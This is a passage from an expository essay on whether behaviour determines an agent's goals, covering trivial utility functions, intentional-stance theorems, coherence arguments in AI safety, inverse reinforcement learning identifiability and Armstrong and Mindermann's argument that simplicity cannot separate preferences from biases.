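Knowing more about the system doesn't help either. Even if we know its whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise, we can fit a utility function to it by assigning 1 to a history if every action in it agrees with the policy, and 0 otherwise. The policy maximises this function wherever the agent starts. Giving 1 point for each action that agrees with the policy can fail. For example, suppose the corridor policy is to go left from cell 1 and right from cells 2 and 3. An agent that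 starts in cell 1 and follows the policy gets 1 point, and the episode ends. If it goes right instead, it gets nothing for that move but then 1 point each for going right from cells 2 and 3, so it scores more by disobeying the policy.

These functions are useless for what people wanted an attribution function to do. Nobody can write the rock's function until the year is over, so it can't be used to predict anything. Such functions are even worse as a guide to what is good for someone. A man who dies of thirst in a desert has maximised the function that assigns 1 to that history. Using this function, a preference utilitarian would conclude that the man got what he wanted, and a machine that learned human values this way would infer that people have never made a mistake.

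An even simpler utility function assigns 0 to every history. Every system maximises it, since all histories score the same. Perhaps we should therefore also require that any behaviour other than the system's own would have scored lower.

### Goals that single out a behaviour

McGregor and colleagues worked out what happens under that demand. In their framework, a system exchanges signals with its surroundings in discrete steps. They describe it only from the outside, by the probability of each output after every possible sequence of inputs and outputs. To interpret the system as having a goal, an observer imagines an environment for it, with a success signal that may go off at each step but that the system never sees. The system's goal is to maximize the probability that success occurs at least once.

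This is a simpler idea of a goal than a discounted sum of rewards. If success in the corridor means reaching cell 4, an agent that paces between cells 2 and 3 for an hour before going there does as well as one that walks straight to it, and neither gains anything by reaching cell 4 again.

The imagined environment represents what the system believes as well as what it wants, and it need not resemble the system's real surroundings. An interpretation is permissible if no other policy would be more likely to succeed in the imagined environment than the system's own. Every system, including the rock on the beach, has at least one permissible interpretation, because the observer can imagine an environment in which success never occurs. Every policy then has zero probability of success, so all of them are optimal.

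A stricter test also requires the system's policy to be the only optimal one. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that the systems that meet this requirement are exactly the deterministic ones, which always give the same output after the same sequence of inputs.

The proof that every deterministic policy qualifies uses an environment that tests whether a system follows the policy. On each step, the environment sends a random input, and success occurs with probability 3/4. After the system's first wrong output, success can no longer occur. A system that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually. One that goes wrong on the first step has only that step's 3/4 chance of success. One that first goes wrong on the tenth step has a chance of 1 − (1/4)¹⁰, about one in a million short of certainty. Any possible deviation, however late or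 unlikely, lowers the chance of success, so the original policy is the only optimal one. The random inputs ensure that the test covers every situation. Success has to stay uncertain on every step because once it was guaranteed, the system's later outputs would make no difference.

The converse is easier to show. A policy that involves chance is a mixture of other policies, so its probability of success is a weighted average of theirs. If going left succeeds with probability 0.8 and going right with probability 0.6, choosing between them with a fair coin succeeds with probability 0.7. An average never exceeds the largest number in it, so some other policy does at least as well as the mixture.

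A rock on a beach is deterministic, at least at the scale we can see, so it passes the stricter test as well. It behaves as if it believed it could succeed only by lying there and rolling over in March. McGregor and colleagues call the theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for detecting agents by some feature of their behaviour that other systems lack.

The problem of many answers becomes much worse when the observer has to infer beliefs along with desires. The possible utility functions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem differ only in scale and zero point, but combinations of beliefs and desires that single out the same policy can have almost nothing in common. An agent that walks right along the corridor may want to reach cell 4 and know the map, or it may believe that a hidden examiner punishes every step to the left.

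Even a reasonable-sounding attribution of beliefs can be misleading in this framework. Suppose that an agent's first step has a 90% chance of success. If it succeeds, action A would bring a second success. If it fails, the agent needs action B to succeed. The agent can't tell which happened, and a second success is worthless, so its best policy is always to choose B. An observer who assumed that the agent was still trying to succeed from its current situation would infer that the agent believed it had probably failed, when it could be 90% sure that it had succeeded. McGregor and colleagues prove that the observer can always update the attributed beliefs by a version of Bayes' rule, but the update has to treat every past step as a failure.

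Limits on a system's memory change the theorem. In a version of a puzzle called the absent-minded driver, a motorway has an endless row of identical exits, and a driver with no memory wants to turn off at the second. If he always turns off, he leaves at the first exit, and if he never does, he drives on forever. If he turns off with probability p at each exit, he succeeds with probability (1 − p)p. This is highest only at p = 1/2, so the best driver without memory tosses a fair coin at each exit and succeeds with probability 1/4. He does poorly compared with a driver who can count to two, who always succeeds. Whether the coin-tosser counts as optimal thus depends on which alternatives the observer compares him with, and the observer can't tell from his behaviour alone which comparison is right.

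McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework only identifies which interpretations are consistent with the behaviour, not which are better. They doubt it would ever be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by attributing to it the belief that it must act exactly as it does. They suspect that studying limits like the driver's could lead to a way to rank interpretations.

### Restricting what the utility function can rank

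One reply to the triviality argument is to reject premise 1, on the grounds that real desires are about things like cheese and warmth, so a utility function shouldn't be free to assign any number to any history. For example, we could require it to be a discounted sum of rewards, each of which depends only on the current state.

This restriction matters. Suppose a house has three rooms, A, B and C, and at each step an occupant can stay put or move to any other room. One occupant goes from A to B to C and back to A, forever. Which rewards on rooms could make this the best policy?

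Let M be the largest of the three rewards and γ the discount factor. The occupant can reach the best room in one step and stay there, which is worth

M + γM + γ²M + … = M/(1 − γ)

No policy can earn more than this total, and the wanderer earns it only if every room has a reward of M, because it keeps visiting all three. Suppose A has a reward of 1, the other rooms have a reward of 0, and γ = 0.9. A wanderer about to enter A collects 1 now, a discounted 0.729 three steps later, and so on, for a total of about 3.7, while moving into A and staying there earns 10.

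So the wanderer maximises a reward on rooms only if all the rooms are worth the same. With equal rewards, staying still and moving at random are just as good as going in circles, so the reward function doesn't explain why the wanderer circles. Anyone who accepts the restriction can therefore say that the wanderer's behaviour isn't aimed at being in any particular room, a conclusion that the triviality argument had ruled out.

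The effect of this restriction depends on what counts as a state. Suppose the wanderer is a night watchman who walks in the same circles because he wants someone to have looked into each room recently. As with the mouse and the red tile, a reward on states can explain what he does if the state also records the relevant part of the past, here how long ago he last checked each room. But an observer who may add anything to the state can add the whole past, and then a reward on states can express any utility function over histories. The restriction therefore rules out the rock's function only if the observer has some reason not to add the whole past.

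The argument about the rooms also assumed that the wanderer knows how the house works. Suppose instead it believes that anyone who stays put or turns back gets locked in an empty cell forever. If A is worth 1 and B, C and the cell are worth nothing, going round in circles is the only way to keep returning to A, so the wanderer is behaving optimally given this belief. The reward still depends only on rooms, as the restriction requires. A strange belief now makes the circling optimal, where before it took a strange utility function. The test that McGregor and colleagues construct uses beliefs in the same way. A restriction on desires therefore has to come with a restriction on beliefs.

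### Asking for a simple function that predicts

One can also accept that the rock maximises something but object to the length of its utility function. *Consequentialists*, an essay meant to explain the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's view of agency, proposes that something is an agent to the extent that a utility function, weighted by simplicity, predicts its behaviour. The rock's function is a record of what the rock did. By contrast, someone who thinks of a dog as an inanimate object can predict how it will fall, but not that it will bark at the postman.

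The essay suggests putting a hundred-dollar bill on the rock. Nearly any agent can use money to get more of whatever it wants, but the rock does nothing with the bill, and anyone can take it back. To describe the rock as a maximiser, we have to suppose that it values behaving exactly as an ordinary rock does. The essay takes the oddity of that supposition as a sign that this is the wrong kind of description.

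To illustrate the simplicity test, suppose a mouse has run a thousand mazes, making about twenty moves in each. Each move is in one of four directions and takes 2 bits to record, so a table of all the moves takes about 40,000 bits. "It takes the shortest route to the cheese", with full instructions for finding shortest routes, might take 3,000 bits. This shorter description also predicts what the mouse will do in the next maze, which the table doesn't cover. For the rock, "it does nothing" is about as short as a description can be, and "it maximises a function that assigns 1 to doing nothing" is longer but makes no further predictions.

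This fits our intuitions about mice and rocks well, but comparing utility functions only with tables exaggerates how much they shorten the description. A direct description of behaviour can also be a program, such as "find the shortest route to the cheese and take it", which makes no reference to utility. More generally, anyone can combine a utility function and a procedure for maximising it into a program that outputs the system's moves, so the shortest direct description can never be much longer than the shortest description in terms of goals. The description in terms of goals can be much shorter only if we restrict the direct descriptions, perhaps by allowing only tables, or only programs that run quickly.

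*Consequentialists* accepts something like this, making the predictive score depend on both the object and the predictor's computing power. Treating a dog as an agent saves people a great deal of work in predicting what it will do. A being with unlimited computing power could predict the dog as a mass of particles, so treating it as an agent would save nothing.

The language of the descriptions is another free choice. In a contrived language, the history of a particular rock could have a one-letter name. The essay argues that other respectable theories have the same gap, since Bayesian reasoning also needs a "reasonable" prior and goes badly wrong with an unreasonable one. That is a fair defence when the differences are large. If it takes 300 bits to translate from either of two languages into the other, switching between them can change the gap between two descriptions by at most 600 bits.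 That can't reverse the mouse's advantage of 37,000 bits, but it can reverse an advantage of 50. A simplicity test's results for a rock and a mouse can therefore hold in any sensible language, while its result for a thermostat or a bacterium still depends on an arbitrary choice of language.

Laurent Orseau and colleagues have developed a Bayesian test along these lines, and MacDermott and colleagues have developed a measure of goal-directedness. Even when such a test shows that goals describe a system well, simplicity may not be enough to separate what the system wants from the mistakes it makes in pursuing it.

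### Do capable agents maximise utility?

The triviality argument became contentious in AI safety because of coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent whose choices don't fit any utility function must be wasting something, as the shopper wasted her three pence. Yudkowsky concluded that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent". If highly capable AI systems will look like maximisers of expected utility, and such maximisers pursue their goals at the expense of everything else, it seems to follow directly from the mathematics that these systems will be dangerous.

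Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that the fact that a system maximises some utility function doesn't show that it is goal-directed. Ronny Fernandez, in a *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, reduces Shah's argument to the premises that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. One of Shah's examples is a robot that twitches because its motors are connected to a random number generator. It doesn't gather resources or resist being switched off, and if it breaks down, its behaviour still maximises the function that assigns 1 to twitching in just that way and breaking at just that moment. Fernandez accepts the argument as technically sound, but thinks it misses an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour.

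Shah still thinks that people may well build goal-directed systems. He expects an agent that contains an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that fits inside an agent has to be fairly simple. But he argues that the reasons for expecting goals must come from facts about how people build and train AI systems rather than from the theorem.

Defenders of the coherence arguments have appealed to such facts. When developers train a system by scoring the results of its actions, circular trades get low scores, so training removes them. A system that wants to trade in circles could exist, but this process would be unlikely to produce one. This is a good argument, and it is compatible with Shah's because it shows that training favours systems that care about results, which is the premise he said was missing.

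*AI Impacts' Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that the agent itself supplies the missing connection. Something that has goals even weakly has a reason to remove its inconsistencies, since they make it lose things it wants, and so it should drift towards maximising utility. Richard Ngo, who had broadly sided with Shah in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), objected that he didn't know what this kind of claim meant, not that it was false. Until someone can say how to infer preferences from a real system, we can't tell whether it has moved closer to maximising them. Ngo later lost confidence in two definitions he had used in his essay, though he stood by its general direction.

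Ngo objects that utility theory handles sequences of decisions badly if utilities attach to states, and fits every behaviour if they attach to whole histories. He also thinks the theory distorts people's actual goals. For example, many people simply refuse to lie, which is easy to say in ordinary language but awkward to express as a ranking of outcomes. He compares the theory to behaviourism, which was more formal than common sense about the mind but less accurate.

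Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, concedes that utility theory by itself doesn't rule out any policy. He proposes adding a simplicity prior. If we expect simple utility functions and simple beliefs, our predictions will differ greatly from those of someone who expects simple policies. The theory then becomes an empirical claim that simple utility functions will tend to explain the behaviour of highly capable agents. Demski admits that the usual coherence arguments don't establish this, and he isn't sure that a modified version could.

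His claim lacks the mathematical certainty that made the original argument attractive, but unlike that argument, it could be false. It also depends on the choices that any simplicity test requires about language, computing power and what counts as a belief. Demski doesn't expect utility functions to be the best description in every case. He would start by assuming that an agent follows a simple policy, which suits a person who never lies, and bring in goals and beliefs where that assumption works badly. For example, when a person is in an unfamiliar situation and has time to think, her old habits are little help in predicting what she will do, but knowing what she wants may help a good deal.

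## Why the same behaviour fits different desires

Even if an agent has a simple goal, an observer still has to find out which goal it is. The designer of the corridor started with a utility function and calculated what the agent would do. The observer has to work in the opposite direction, inferring what the agent wants from what it does.

Suppose the left exit leads to a crumb and the right exit to a piece of cheese. An observer who knows the layout watches an agent in cell 1 go left. At least three different agents would do this:

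- An impatient agent values the crumb at 1 and the cheese at 3, with a discount factor of g = 0.5. The cheese is three steps away, so it is worth only 0.75.
- A crumb-lover values the crumb at 3 and the cheese at 1, with g = 0.9.
- A misinformed agent values the crumb at 1 and the cheese at 3, with g = 0.9, but wrongly believes that the right exit is locked.

The observer can learn more by starting the agent in cell 2, where both exits are two steps away. The impatient agent now goes right, because the cheese is worth 1.5 to it and the crumb 0.5. The other two still go left, even from cell 3, right next to the cheese. The crumb-lover values the cheese at 1 there and the crumb at 3 × 0.81 = 2.43, while the misinformed agent believes it can't get the cheese. Since both go left from every cell, the observer can't tell them apart by watching them in this corridor. The difference matters to anyone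 who wants to help, because only the misinformed agent would gain from hearing that the door is open.

A second corridor with the prizes swapped distinguishes the crumb-lover from the misinformed agent. From cell 1, the crumb-lover now walks right to the crumb and the misinformed agent goes left to the cheese. But a pessimist, also with g = 0.9, can match the crumb-lover even in the second corridor. The pessimist values the crumb at 1 and the cheese at 3, but believes that any door with cheese behind it opens only one time in nine and that a stuck door ends the episode. It therefore expects 3 × 1/9 = 1/3 from the cheese and 1 from the crumb. The crumb is three times as good, as it is for the crumb-lover, so the two make the same choices in every corridor with these prizes, unless experience changes the pessimist's belief.

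### Rescaling, and too few environments

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the problem in 2000. They already knew that several rewards can fit one policy, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Early methods needed a rule for choosing among these rewards, such as picking the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

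*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. One is representational ambiguity, which exists because the rewards can be rescaled. No observation can remove it, but it does no harm.

Experimental ambiguity arises when the observer has seen the agent in too few situations. For example, suppose two agents without false beliefs both have g = 0.9 and value the crumb at 3, but one values the cheese at 1 and the other at 2. Both go left from every cell of the original corridor. To tell them apart, the observer could put the cheese one step away and the crumb five steps away. The crumb is then worth 3 × 0.9⁴, or about 1.97, so the first agent walks to the crumb and the second takes the cheese. Amin and Singh prove that choosing the right environments eliminates this kind of ambiguity, and that in some settings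 a small number of environments is enough. They have in mind an experimenter who can ask a driver to cross several terrains or watch a mouse in several enclosures.

Researchers were slow to use this remedy. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most earlier work relied on data from a single fixed environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment may not be enough to determine the reward. The choice of environment also matters, since the paper gives a pair of environments in which a reward learned in the first works in both, but a reward learned in the second can fail in the first.

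### A bonus that changes nothing

Reward functions can look very different and still produce the same behaviour. Suppose we keep the exits at 1 and 3, with g = 0.9, and add a bonus of 9 for stepping into cell 2 and a penalty of 10 for stepping out of it. The agent behaves as it did before, even though the new reward function seems to describe an agent that loves cell 2. The penalty always comes one step after the bonus, so at the time of the bonus it counts as 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the two cancel. An agent that starts in cell 2 gets the penalty whichever way it goes, so the penalty doesn't affect its choice.

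The general recipe is called potential shaping. Assign any number Φ to each state, with zero for the states that end the episode, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R′ = R + gΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, Φ is 10 for cell 2 and 0 elsewhere. Ng and two colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are best.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what remains unknown to an observer with unlimited data. If the agent always acts optimally, a great deal remains unknown. For example, with the crumb worth 1 and g = 0.9, the agent goes right from every cell whether the cheese is worth 1.3 or 1,000.

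An observer can learn more about an agent's desires if the agent sometimes makes mistakes. Many methods assume that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value of taking the action and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. In cell 1, going right is worth 2.43 and going left 1. With β = 1, the agent goes right about 81% of the time. If the cheese were worth 4, it would do so about 90% of the time. An observer who knows β can therefore infer the strength of the preference from how often the agent goes right. Skalse and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, this kind of inference leaves only potential shaping and the rewards for impossible moves undetermined.

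An agent with β = 0.5 and exits worth 2 and 6 also goes right 81% of the time, so the observer needs to know β to infer what the exits are worth. The observer also can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the moves to the left are mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare inverse reinforcement learning with an older method that economists use to infer preferences from sequences of choices. Both methods lead to the same formula for the choice probabilities, but the economists assume that the agent always chooses optimally and that the observer sees only some of what the agent sees. On their reading, the agent had a reason for each of the 19% of moves to the left, perhaps a draught from the right, which the observer failed to notice.

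Recent work has extended these limits. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains why shaping cannot be detected from behaviour even when the agent chooses with some randomness. The choice probabilities depend only on differences between the values of the available actions, so anything that raises all those values equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar limit for very general states and actions, including continuous ones. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls the failure "a fact about the model" rather than a result of any estimation method.

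Researchers usually get a single answer by adopting a convention, such as assigning zero reward to one particular action in each state. Like measuring heights from sea level, this makes the numbers definite and comparable, but it is no reason to think that the agent is really indifferent to that action.

Often there is no need to identify a unique reward. Skalse and colleagues call an application tolerant of an ambiguity if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. For example, a robot that only has to copy an expert in the expert's own workshop can use any reward that fits. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps improved its recommendations by learning a model of route preferences from 110 million trips. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims only to preserve how other players would best respond, not to recover the exact reward, but finds that data from one fixed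 pair of policies can be insufficient even for that.

The tolerance can disappear when the environment changes. Suppose the reward may depend on both where a move starts and where it ends. In the corridor, a step to the right never lands the agent one cell to the left, so the data don't constrain the reward for such a slip. If someone then waxes the floor and slips become common, a learned reward may give them a very high or very low value. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the results of actions differ between the two environments, the learned reward can take essentially any value.

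### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

So far, the observer has known how the agent turns desires into actions. The pessimist in the corridor shows what happens when the observer doesn't know this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that unknown rationality is a further source of ambiguity, and a worse one than the others, because it may remain no matter how many environments the observer sees the agent in.

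They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy. It contains all of the person's reasoning, along with every bias, false belief and lapse of attention. The person follows the policy π = p(R), and the observer has to infer both p and R from π.

Armstrong and Mindermann make inferring a person's desires as easy as possible by letting the observer know the environment and the person's entire policy π, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. More watching can't help this observer, who already predicts every action perfectly. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner turns that reward function into that policy.

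Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given.

So a woman who drinks tea every morning may love tea, or she may hate it and have a planner that leads her to drink it anyway. Her behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. The second half of the theorem is that any planner able to produce the policy can do so from some reward. An observer can therefore reject a planner only if no reward could make it produce the observed behaviour.

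A machine that tries to help a person can do badly if it doesn't know which desires the person has. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its shortfall from the best policy is at least half the largest possible shortfall. Suppose that under a reward function R the best policy scores 10 and the worst scores −6, a gap of 16. The machine's policy scores v, so it falls short by 10 − v. If the person's true reward is instead −R, the worst policy becomes the best and scores 6, while the machine's policy scores −v and falls short by 6 + v. The two shortfalls add up to 16, so at least one of them is 8 or more. If R is the reward function with the largest possible gap, no policy can guarantee a shortfall of less than half that gap.

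### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Results like the first theorem are common in the study of learning, and the usual answer is to prefer simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that this preference, known as Occam's razor, doesn't rule out a planner that ignores its input, even though such a planner looks contrived.

They start with three absurd pairs that are compatible with any policy π:

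- The indifferent planner with zero reward. The person wants nothing, and the planner returns π whatever the reward.
- The greedy planner with a reward for doing what the person does. The reward is 1 for the action that π takes in each state and 0 for any other, and the planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward.
- The same pair with both parts reversed. The reward is −1 for the action that π takes and 0 for any other, and the planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward.

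Unlike the far-sighted corridor agent that received a point for each approved move, a greedy planner looks only at the next action, so it never disobeys now to collect more points later.

The measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. Suppose the shortest program for a woman's complete policy is a million bits long. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair gives back this policy. If the instruction to do this takes 100 bits, no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits, because otherwise it would give a shorter program for the policy. A few extra instructions are enough to build each absurd pair from the policy. If these also take 100 bits, each absurd pair is at most 1,000,100 bits long, which is within 200 bits of the shortest compatible pair.

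A sensible account of the woman contains more information, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to influence judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If such details add 50,000 bits to the policy, a simplicity prior makes the sensible account about 2^49,900 times less probable than an absurd one.

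A separate, simpler argument reverses both the planner and the reward. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to any reward as p would respond to its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. The reversed description adds only two minus signs, so a woman who seeks what she loves is about as simple to describe as a woman who hates those same things and is systematically terrible at avoiding them. A prior based on description length therefore barely helps to distinguish the two.

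Armstrong and Mindermann call their general results "semi-formal", and some parts are much better established than others. As with the rock and the mouse, the results depend on the language used for the descriptions, so Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the operations that build the absurd pairs, such as applying a planner to a reward or reversing both, add at most a small number of bits. For any such language, they prove that the absurd pairs are among the simplest and that reversal adds few bits. How small the number must be is a matter of judgement. Under a simplicity prior, even a 20-bit difference means odds of about a million to one. If minimising took 20 more bits to describe than maximising in some language, the prior would strongly favour the woman who seeks what she loves, but only because of the choice of language. Another equally respectable language could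 favour the reverse.

They only conjecture that a sensible pair is much longer, because proving it would require defining "sensible", which would come close to solving the whole problem. Their evidence is that people's judgements about rationality contain many details that the behaviour leaves open. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choices in a famous gambling puzzle were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A description of someone's desires and biases therefore includes information about whoever is describing them. Armstrong later summarised this in a short post, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, which argues that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does, so the extra information must come from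 somewhere else.

The conjecture could be wrong if a woman's brain really does combine something like desires with something like a planner, because the shortest program for her policy might work in the same way. The sensible pair would then be hardly longer than that program. This would weaken the argument but not overturn it. The absurd pairs would still be just as short, so we could not use Occam's razor to choose the sensible one.

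Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. One might penalise slow programs, since the greedy planner seems to run the whole policy once for each available action to find which one earns the 1. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a planner able to read the reward's source code could run the policy only once. One might instead require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three absurd pairs. But someone could then use the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy planner in the rest, choosing the split so that the overall planner and reward were about equally complex.

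### Assuming some rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people do manage to work out what others want, and that their conclusions often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, they conclude that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions, and compare the need for them to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. They see their result as "no reason for despair", because a few modest assumptions might be enough to infer the rest from data. Armstrong later tried out some normative assumptions in a toy model.

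The most popular assumption is that people are Boltzmann-rational, which allows only for random errors. Suppose that every evening a man sets his alarm for six in the morning, and every morning he turns it off and stays in bed. If his errors were random, he would get up on some mornings. A method that makes this assumption therefore concludes that he prefers to sleep and sets the alarm for some other reason. His friends would say that he wants to get up but is weak-willed at six in the morning. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, so an observer who sides with the friends is relying on a view about whether his evening or morning choices better reflect what he wants.

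Dennett's intentional stance aims to predict behaviour, whereas the "preference stance" Armstrong describes in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* is meant to find out what people want so that someone can satisfy it. Dennett's stance can allow for irrationality wherever that improves the predictions. But compatible pairs all predict the same behaviour, so we can't use predictive success to determine which preferences to satisfy.

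An attribution function could return a definite answer by including a normative assumption. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that the answer would then depend on the assumption as well as the behaviour. Two people who adopted different assumptions could agree about everything a system would ever do and still disagree about what it wanted, and no further observation of its behaviour could resolve their disagreement.

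### Building in known biases

Psychologists have measured many biases, so one might put those into the planner and infer the desires that remain. Researchers have tried this for several biases, including hyperbolic discounting. People often prefer a larger, later reward while both options are distant but switch to the smaller, earlier one when it is close, which would describe the man with the alarm. Owain Evans and colleagues built methods that infer such biases and the person's preferences at the same time.

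These methods handle particular biases well on problems designed for them, but they assume that the pattern is a bias. The observations show only that the man's choice changes between evening and morning. Treating the change as an error in the planner, rather than as a desire for warmth that grows towards dawn, is again a normative assumption. It is reasonable, especially if he complains about his own behaviour, but giving his complaints more weight than what he chooses in the morning is another normative assumption.

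A list of biases will also never be complete, so it matters how much harm a small error does. Skalse and Abate found discouraging answers for two basic parts of the observer's model, the discount factor and the effects of actions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that if potential shaping doesn't change the behaviour a model predicts, which is true of the standard models, the model isn't robust to any error in the discount factor, however small.

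In the corridor, for example, suppose the agent's true discount factor is 0.89 and the observer assumes 0.9. The observer may then settle on a reward with a bonus of 900 for entering cell 2 and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it, because at 0.9 the two cancel exactly. At 0.89, the penalty counts as only 890, so every visit to cell 2 yields a net reward of 10, which is more than either exit is worth. A machine that used this reward with the correct discount factor would move in and out of cell 2 forever, although the agent it had watched walked straight to the cheese.

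An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), proved a weaker result, which applied only if the learned reward had to have exactly the same best policies as the true one. It said that a slightly wrong discount factor would presumably give similar policies. The later theorem shows that this isn't guaranteed. But the theorem concerns the worst case, and nothing would lead a method that favours small rewards to choose a bonus of 900. Skalse and Abate also cite a 2021 experimental study in which wrong models of behaviour sometimes led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced those errors.

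Another option is to learn the planner from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the model of behaviour and the reward in separate steps, and reported serious practical difficulties. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators and keeps every reward that could explain their behaviour, a set that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, every reward would stay in the set if the demonstrators could be irrational in any way at all, so the set can shrink only because the method assumes some connection between what they want and what they do.

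### Looking inside

The discussion so far applies to an observer who knows only the policy. The two coin-collecting robots had the same policy but different programs, and it seemed natural to say that only one of them contained a utility function. Perhaps an observer could also identify the planner and the reward by inspecting the agent's program.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, which is very strong, and Bob can beat her only with one unlikely hand. But Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so they compare cards and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. Both desires lead her to call, even though they are opposites here.

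If Alice ran on a computer program, we could read it to see what she wants. If she wants money, the program might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above 50%. If she wants Bob, it might estimate the chance from his behaviour and call if it is below 50%.

That conclusion depends on the labels being accurate. If the number called "chance of winning" in the first program were really her chance of losing, that Alice would be calling in order to lose. Programmers usually choose accurate names, but neurons have no names, so anyone studying a brain has to work out what its states represent before inferring desires from them.

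June Ku's project MetaEthical.AI is an unusually detailed attempt to do this. Ku wants to define a goal for an AI by finding the utility functions of human brains and combining them. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* starts from a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. Nobody has such a model. It would specify what each state leads to and what would have happened if the state had been different. Ku then looks for the decision algorithm, a formal object with beliefs and preferences, that best describes each brain.

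A candidate must come with a translation from brain states to states of the algorithm. Letting the brain run for a moment and then translating the result must always give the same decision as translating first and then running the algorithm. Among the candidates that pass, Ku prefers those that greatly compress the description of how the brain changes from one state to the next, have coherent probabilities, are instrumentally rational (they choose good means to their ends), and explain as much of the brain as possible.

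Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is about policies, so it doesn't apply directly to Ku's procedure, which uses more than a policy. The procedure could assign different utility functions to two brains that always produced the same behaviour. The absurd pairs could still arise in a new form, depending on the details of the procedure.

The reversed pair fails because an algorithm that consistently chooses what it likes least isn't instrumentally rational. But this test works because Ku designed the procedure to favour rational interpretations. That is the sort of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann said was necessary, and it didn't come from the brain's causal structure.

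The greedy pair is harder to exclude. Suppose the translation computes what the brain is about to do and labels that action with a 1. A greedy algorithm that picks the action labelled 1 will then always agree with the brain, so the two routes lead to the same decision. It is also instrumentally rational, because it always maximises the utility given by the label. An algorithm with zero utility everywhere is rational too, because no choice is worse than any other. Excluding these algorithms therefore depends on Ku's remaining criteria. If the translation does all the computation, the algorithm explains very little of what happens in the brain, so the demands for compression and for explaining as much as possible should count against it. This argument is plausible, and a prior on policies could not offer as much, but it doesn't prove that the criteria would select the sensible algorithm.

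The criteria can also conflict. For the man with the alarm, instrumental rationality favours an algorithm with a desire to sleep in the morning. But an algorithm with a desire to get up, which it fails to act on, might compress his brain better if that desire also explained how he spends his evenings, what he writes in his diary and why he is irritated at noon. No fact about his brain determines how much better the compression must be to justify a given loss of rationality, so someone has to decide.

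Ku refines the resulting preferences using the person's higher-order preferences, which the algorithm can include. These are the person's standards for what to value and how to decide. The rational utility function is the one the brain would reach by making better decisions according to those standards, without "unrelated distortions" of its values. Because a brain is messy, Ku proposes simulating many ways the person could develop and combining the results, with more weight on those where the person follows their standards well and remains recognisably the same person.

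In the discussion below the outline, one commenter asked how to recognise a distortion, since "one person's bias may be another person's taste". Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards. The person's standards, rather than the observer's, therefore determine what counts as a distortion, and the whole result depends on identifying them correctly. The procedure finds them the same way it finds every other preference, by choosing the algorithm that best meets the criteria.

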